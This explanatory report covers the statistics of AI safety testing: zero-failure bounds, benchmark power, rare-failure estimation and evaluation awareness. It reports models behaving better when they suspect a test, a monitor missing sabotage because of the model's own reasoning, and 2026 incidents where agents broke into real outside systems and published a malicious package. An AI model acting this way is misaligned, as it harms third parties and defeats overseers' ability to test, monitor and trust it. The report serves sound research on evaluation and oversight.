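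OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of its high threshold but had not reached it, without explaining what result would have put them over. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help "consistently or completely" with the key stages of making a weapon. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic stated thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on.

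Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that. A developer that compares such scores with a threshold could put a model in the wrong tier even with a perfect rule for combining domains.

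A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended high thresholds, arguing that test scores overstate what models can do in practice, where work takes longer and requires more memory. That argument was reasonable for the models of 2025, but it is less persuasive now that models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Reports have improved unevenly since then. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic's much longer document did the same in several places. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new information in the August report that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. GovAI also values the Risk Reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

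Until 2024, Anthropic specified tests in advance. It now relies on judgement because a fixed test can miss a new danger or trigger an alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The saturated research tests support this argument, since a rule based on them would have stopped working.

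Anthropic also admits that this flexibility has a drawback. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Acting as if a model might have crossed a threshold is reasonable in doubtful cases, and developers can do it without first resolving the doubt.

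Stein-Perlman mainly asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. A company could do this and still change its tests between models, by stating for each model which results its decision depended on. Anthropic already does part of this when it names weaknesses that keep a model out of CB-2. If a later model overcomes those weaknesses and Anthropic still keeps it out of CB-2, outsiders can ask for a new reason.

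## What a result of zero failures can show

Developers can also support a safety claim with a test with no observed failures, because that result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same failure rate, p, on each of n independent trials. Its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

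1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

| Prompts, all passed | Example | 95% upper bound |
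|---|---|---|
| 24 | One hazard category in MLCommons' jailbreak test, without attacks | 11.7% (3/n gives 12.5%) |
| 1,000 | One hazard category in AILuminate | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | All twelve categories in AILuminate | 0.025%, or one in 4,000 |

If a model passes all 12,000 AILuminate prompts, its pooled failure rate is probably below 0.025%. But only 1,000 of those prompts are about weapons, so the bound for weapons is 0.3%, twelve times as high. The two bounds are consistent, because a model with a pooled rate of 0.025% would average three failures in 12,000 prompts, and all three could involve weapons. For the earlier model that received 10,000 weapons requests a day, the weapons bound corresponds to at most 30 failures a day, and the pooled bound to at most two or three.

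Picking out clean categories after the test is riskier still. A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts in each of twelve categories has only a 5% chance of a clean result in any given category, but a 46% chance in at least one, which a seller could advertise.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate but doesn't show how much likelier the model is to be safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possibilities: the model has a high failure rate, pᵤ, or an acceptable one, pₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability in the first case divided by its probability in the second:

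Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A Λ₀ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ₀ near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur usually sets pₛ at half of pᵤ, because a 50% reduction is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports.

On a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a risky model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of zero failures, and an acceptable model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 7.4% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.073, so if someone thought the model was equally likely to be risky or acceptable before the test, a result of zero failures should lower their estimate that it is risky from 50% to 7%. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the estimate falls only to 44%.

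To find how many prompts a test needs, choose a target ratio τ and let r = pₛ/pᵤ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (pᵤ × (1 − r))

Kaur also calculates how many prompts are needed to limit false certification, in which a model with a given failure rate passes without a failure. This calculation reverses the rule of three by going from a failure rate to a number of prompts. The table shows that number for each goal when r is 0.5.

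| What a clean result achieves | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If testers certify a model only when it gets through 299 prompts without a failure, they will wrongly certify a model with a 1% failure rate less than 5% of the time. But they will also reject a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% about 78% of the time.

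Kaur bases the choice of τ on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start out even, a test with no failures has to cut the odds that the model is risky to a hundredth of their starting value. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1%. A developer who began with odds of 9 to 1 that the model was acceptable would need only about 480. People who trust a model more therefore need less evidence to release it, which is a reason for them to state their starting odds.

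### The boundary for feasible tests

If testers can afford at most N prompts, they can reverse the formula to find the lowest failure rate at which a clean result would still meet their target:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With N = 100,000 and both τ and r at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, zero failures on all 100,000 prompts would cut the odds that the model is risky by less than half. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in categories with rates below the boundary and rely on other kinds of evidence. Whether any category of catastrophic harm falls below the boundary is unknown, because nobody has measured most of these rates well.

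The boundary depends heavily on two assumptions, the required reduction in the odds and the limit of 100,000 prompts. Halving the odds is a weak standard for a catastrophic risk, and requiring a hundredfold reduction would raise the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues drew 3.1 million responses from each model they tested. The boundary would be far lower if every response counted as an independent trial, but the responses answered only 313 different requests.

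### A clean result compared with one failure

Kaur shows that whether a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the failure rate. The table gives the chance that a model is the riskier of the two after a test of 520 prompts, if that chance was 50% before the test.

| Failure rates compared | After a clean result | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
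| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

Zero failures and one failure are equally strong evidence when the riskier model's failure rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Zero failures is the stronger evidence above that rate and the weaker evidence below it.

In the first two rows, one failure makes the model look safer, as a clean result does. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests the lower rate. Kaur's comparison at 1% is therefore between two results that both favour the model, with the clean result carrying 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. One failure counts against the model only when the riskier rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the riskier rate is between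 0.13% and 0.27%.

If testers get nerve agent instructions from a model and confirm that they work, they know that the model can produce them. But a test with no failures, however large, is almost no evidence that the model can't.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, using the number of prompts in each suite and assumed failure rates. Kaur did not run the suites on any model.

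| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a 1% failure rate | At 0.1% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 14.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 15–19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | almost 0% | 12.2% | 59.3% |

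Power is the chance that a suite would detect the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5%. The range for StrongREJECT is an estimate based on its size. The other three suites have between 299 and 2,100 prompts, and their power is between that of XSTest and that of SafetyBench. None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, a common target that would take about 3,700 prompts per model. At a failure rate of 8%, four of them reach 80%.

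Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing with zero failures. None is large enough to do the same for a model with a 0.1% failure rate. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that one model fails less than 1% of the time but too small to show which of two models is safer.

Even a large benchmark may not test for the failure in question. SafetyBench has the highest power, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The 250 XSTest prompts are all harmless requests. A perfect result on either would reveal little about whether a model gives out weapons instructions. Kaur acknowledges this but compares all eight benchmarks because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim.

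### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. After n separate campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur gives invented examples. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to do the same if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns are slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign in the first example. If it breaks 90% of both,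 a failed campaign doesn't change the odds.

The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in all three examples, so a high rate alone doesn't make a test informative. Testers also need to know how often the attack works on models that are acceptably safe. They can measure q₁, the success rate on unsafe models, by using a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous behavior. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the behavior.

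The 1,000 random attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard included 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5. If Claude had been as easy to break as Gemini, and the attacks were independent, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in ten million. This is strong evidence that Claude resists FAR.AI's toolkit better than Gemini does.

A campaign counts as one trial, no matter how many messages it includes. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each after seeing the last reply, has run one campaign. By this standard, Gray Swan's 5.7 million attack attempts, made by 4,508 people, count as far fewer than 5.7 million trials.

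### Why averaging can't add evidence

A score calculated from recorded responses can't contain more evidence than the responses themselves. Kaur cites a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to support this. A score groups several possible results together, and its likelihood ratio is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme ratio in the group.

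Reporting only a grade can hide much of the evidence that a result of zero failures provides. AILuminate's "Excellent" grade, for example, allows up to 12 violating responses in 12,000. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. If a reader learns that it had no failures in 12,000 responses, the chance that it has the higher rate falls to about 0.2%. If the reader learns only that it was graded "Excellent", the chance falls only to 37%.

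Averaging twelve categories with no observed failures into a score of 100% doesn't strengthen the evidence about any of them. If testers have kept the responses, they can regrade them with a better grader, which may find failures that the original labels missed.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of versions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound after zero failures would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation.

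Repeating prompts causes a similar problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each, and reported harmful responses on four prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that draw harmful responses is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Some prompts may also fail every time, as one did for Model F. If a model gives 1,000 harmless responses to 100 prompts, the upper bound on the share of such prompts is 3%, not 0.3%, because the test covers only 100 prompts.

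The grader also has to apply the same standard to every response. If it misses a third of violating responses, as FAR.AI's grader did on biology, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 prompts with no recorded failures rises from 0.3% to about 0.45%. Testers can also get zero failures by re-reading only the flagged responses and dismissing the doubtful ones.

A larger test can't make up for prompts that differ from real use. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a system that gave bomb instructions in reply to Morse code. That system could pass a test of a million prompts in plain English. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of three in a million on its failure rate, but only for prompts like those in the test.

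Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, by two measures of text similarity. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. The comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

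### Models that suspect a test

A result of zero failures is also weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The test was for the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. But if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, as in the earlier sandbox example, and it suspected one in 96% of 1,000 clean runs, only the other 40 runs would show how it behaves when unsuspecting. Those 40 runs would put an upper bound of about 7% on its failure rate when unsuspecting, instead of 0.3%. More prompts would help little if the model suspected a test every time. Kaur makes the related point that if a model settles on one strategy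 for the whole test, all its responses reflect that single choice.

Evidence is limited on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But cheema found almost nothing in the system card about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

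In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A model that cheats 34% of the time has about a one in 4,000 chance of getting through 20 independent runs without cheating. At 7%, the chance is 23%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

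Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in actual use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

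For models like these, a result of zero failures could overstate the failure rate in real use, while for Fable 5.2 on peralice's task, it would understate that rate. Testers can't assume in which direction the result will be wrong for a new model, but they can run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the failure rates.

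## Estimating failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, testers would need about three million independent prompts without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is probably below one in a million. Few can run that many, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from much smaller tests. In an early attempt, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often prompts from an artificial distribution would lead a model to produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) when it always picks the most likely token. Later methods estimate failure rates for whole responses.

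### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The per-prompt failure probability may be one in 100 for one prompt and one in a billion for another, even if neither has produced a failure yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast how a model would do on far more prompts than they had tested:

1. Choose 100 to 1,000 prompts of the kind that users will send, and estimate the model's failure probability p on each.
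2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of all the prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n reaches: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The result, p(n), is the forecast failure probability of the worst prompt among n. (Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b in the fourth step, which doesn't follow from the line in the third.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

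In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's failure probability by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the 1% most likely to fail begin at a failure probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst prompt has a probability of about one in 32,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

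| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

If testers had sent each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But someone who finds the worst of 100,000 prompts could, according to the forecast, get a harmful answer within a few hundred tries.

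The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure when users send n prompts once each. That chance can be high even if every prompt has a low failure probability.

### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

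Sampling enough responses to so many requests would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments the team used a stand-in, the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any text.

They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for the worst ones. The table shows both methods' average errors, converted into multiples of the true value.

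| What they forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 test prompts | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of fifty on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 harmful requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A developer who gets only one forecast can't tell whether it falls within that range. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

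The direction of the errors matters too, since a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. Forecasts from the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% of the time for forecasts from the bell curve.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer needs to know. The team sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether each response contained a key term from the instructions. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would work more than half the time. However, searching for a key term is a crude way to grade responses, and the experiment required at least a million of them.

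The method also worked on requests that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business might write for its chatbot, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast how many other system prompts would lead the model to choose the bad answer, using only test sets in which none had. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

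Ten data points determine each forecast, so an unusual test set can shift it a lot. More seriously, the line describes only prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a code that the model's safety training never covered, and the model always answers such requests. In 98% of cases, a test of 1,000 requests would include none of them, and nobody could infer from the other scores that they exist.

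Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set contained. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but checking that directly would require running billions of prompts.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events, as a cheaper way to measure failure probabilities. Angell and colleagues developed it for language models in 2026, so that a forecast no longer has to rely on the probability of one fixed sentence. Their method needs the model's weights (its parameters), a list of prompts and a grader:

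1. Make a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity while it writes.
2. Sample k responses to a prompt from the less safe version, and have the grader label them.
3. Give each violating response a weight, equal to the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the less safe version would.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

As a formula, the estimate for a prompt is:

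estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is violating and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of that response under the original and the less safe version.

Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 tries and the less safe version fails half the time. If testers took 500 responses from the original, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If they took 500 from the less safe version instead, they would see about 250 failures, with an average weight of 0.0002. Their estimate of the original model's failure rate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000.

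Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against the 10,000 responses per request they had drawn from the original models. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. At 500 samples per request, testing one model takes about 157,000 responses instead of 3.1 million. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed the most where failures were rarest.

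The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 tries has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 tries, and the team left out requests where that happened. For one request to the open model Phi-4, importance sampling gave a failure probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to check in practice by ordinary sampling.

The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can greatly underestimate the probability of failure if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose half of the original's failures give instructions plainly and half hide them in a story, and the less safe version almost never writes stories. Most runs would then include no stories, and their estimates would be about half the true probability. The method also doesn't remove grader errors.

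The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models, though developers can use it on their own models. Angell and colleagues tested small models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, and only on single messages.

### From one request to new ones

An accurate failure probability for one prompt may be far off for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewordings often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

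They therefore calculated the risk over a whole set of prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts with a failure probability of τ or less. The chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ is:

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of the test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one such prompt is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

To check this formula, the team used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the risk on the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

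The formula also doesn't work for the rarest failures. If no test prompt has a failure probability above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many new prompts users send. A developer would then have to extend the tail of the distribution, as Jones and colleagues do, using the more accurate probabilities from importance sampling.

### Climbing towards a rare failure

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's weights or word probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and responses. The team used it to study two failures that waste computing power: responses of 20,000 tokens or more, and responses that repeat themselves almost without end.

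It works by moving towards the failure in stages:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts. Each starts as a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula converts into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate.
2. Send the prompts to the model and measure how long each response is.
3. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses, and record the length that separates them from the rest.
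4. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting a change only if the response stays above that length, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until at least 10% of the responses reach 20,000 tokens.
6. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For the open model OLMo-3-7B, with its own vocabulary as the surrogate, the longest 10% of responses in the first stage had at least 479 tokens. Among prompts whose responses reached that length, the top 10% produced at least 992 tokens. Among those that reached 992 tokens, 38.5% produced 20,000 or more. The estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%. This estimate required 2,800 responses.

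The rarer the failure, the more this method reduces the number of responses needed. Eshra and colleagues estimated that, with high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce a response of 20,000 tokens for about one random prompt in 3,000. They used 3,700 responses to make this estimate, and plain sampling with that many would have found only about one such case. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of the longest GPT-5.4 responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

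The team also tested ten open models, using the same surrogate for all of them. The estimated probability of a runaway response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In four cases, the team compared the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs with plain sampling, and each average fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The team makes no claim about RARETRAP's accuracy for failures rarer than those in the four cases.

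These percentages describe strings of random tokens, which few users would send. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of these strings in the first stage. The choice of surrogate also changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. On repetition, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B have similar estimates with one surrogate (5.7% and 5.0%), but with another, Nemotron's estimate is about seven times Qwen's (0.61% and 0.09%). Eshra and colleagues present the results as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

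RARETRAP also needs a failure that can be more or less severe. Length works well because a 992-token response is a step towards a 20,000-token one. If a model refuses every request for weapons instructions until it complies with one, all the refusals get the same score, so the scores can't guide the search towards the failure. Testers would need a grader that could tell a firm refusal from one that was close to compliance.

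### The incidents of July 2026

Developers can also search records of their models' past behavior for rare failures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began the search of its own cybersecurity tests that led it to raise its misalignment rating. It found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

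The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The three incidents went as follows:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
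- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password or other credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The search missed an incident that Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. It was in another set of runs with internet access. In one run from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine after its own target became unreachable and its attempts to abandon the task failed.

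Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. According to its assessment, published in September, an initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

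### Seven runs in 481 million

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. But most of the transcripts came from runs that gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. Counting only the runs with such an opportunity gives a very different rate.

| Runs | What the models did | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search, 481 million | Broke into real outside systems | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
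| Anthropic's first search, 141,006 | Broke into real outside systems | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, 43 | Took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations | 9 | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercises with Mythos 5, 150 | Took a severely harmful action | about 123 | 82% |

The third row comes from a separate incident, which the institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time. With only 43 runs, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%.

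For the last row, Anthropic built simulated exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope. An automated tester tried to draw out bad behavior, so the 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every run where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, it had also correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

The four rows count different things, so their rates don't measure a single tendency, but they show how much a pooled average can mislead. A developer that knew only the rate of one in 69 million might expect never to see such an attack, even though a model with internet access and a hacking task it can't complete may attack outsiders in a large share of runs.

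### What a search can find

A benchmark can reveal only the kinds of failure its designers thought to test. These incidents required an unlikely combination: an open connection nobody knew about, instructions stating that no connection existed, a target the model couldn't reach, and 10 to 34 hours of work per run. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, and its pre-release checks found no sign of behavior this severe. It has since added such exercises to its standard tests.

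Full records also let people revise their account of what happened, which a list of pass and fail labels would not allow. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps.

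But a search finds failures only after they have happened. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

A search can also miss failures that are in the records. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a language model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The wide search found the incident, but finding four known cases doesn't show how many unknown ones it would catch. To measure that, Anthropic could plant invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

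Real-time monitoring can limit the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is probing the edge of its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Its designers knew what to look for because of the earlier incidents.

### What each method assumes about future prompts

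| Method | Access needed | Assumption about future prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Word probabilities, or many responses per prompt | They resemble the test prompts, and the worst ones continue the same trend |
| Importance sampling | The model's weights | None for a prompt already tested; new prompts must resemble the test prompts |
| RARETRAP | Prompts and responses only | None, because the estimate covers only its own random prompts |
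| Search of records | Full transcripts | None for past failures; as a forecast, future use must resemble past use |

Attackers break the assumption that future prompts will resemble earlier ones, because they repeat whatever works. Suppose one harmful request in 100,000 uses a wording that succeeds half the time. If the wording spreads online and appears in one harmful request in 1,000, it will cause 100 times as many failures, although the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such shifts, but they suggest updating the forecast continuously from real traffic, which would reveal the change as it happened.

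Records of past failures become less useful when the model changes. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. A count of Mythos 5's failures would overstate the newer model's risk in that setting and could understate it in settings where the newer model does worse. OpenAI has tried to address this problem with "deployment simulation", which tests a model in conversations like those it will have after release. Eshra and colleagues point out that such direct tests still become imprecise when failures are rare enough.

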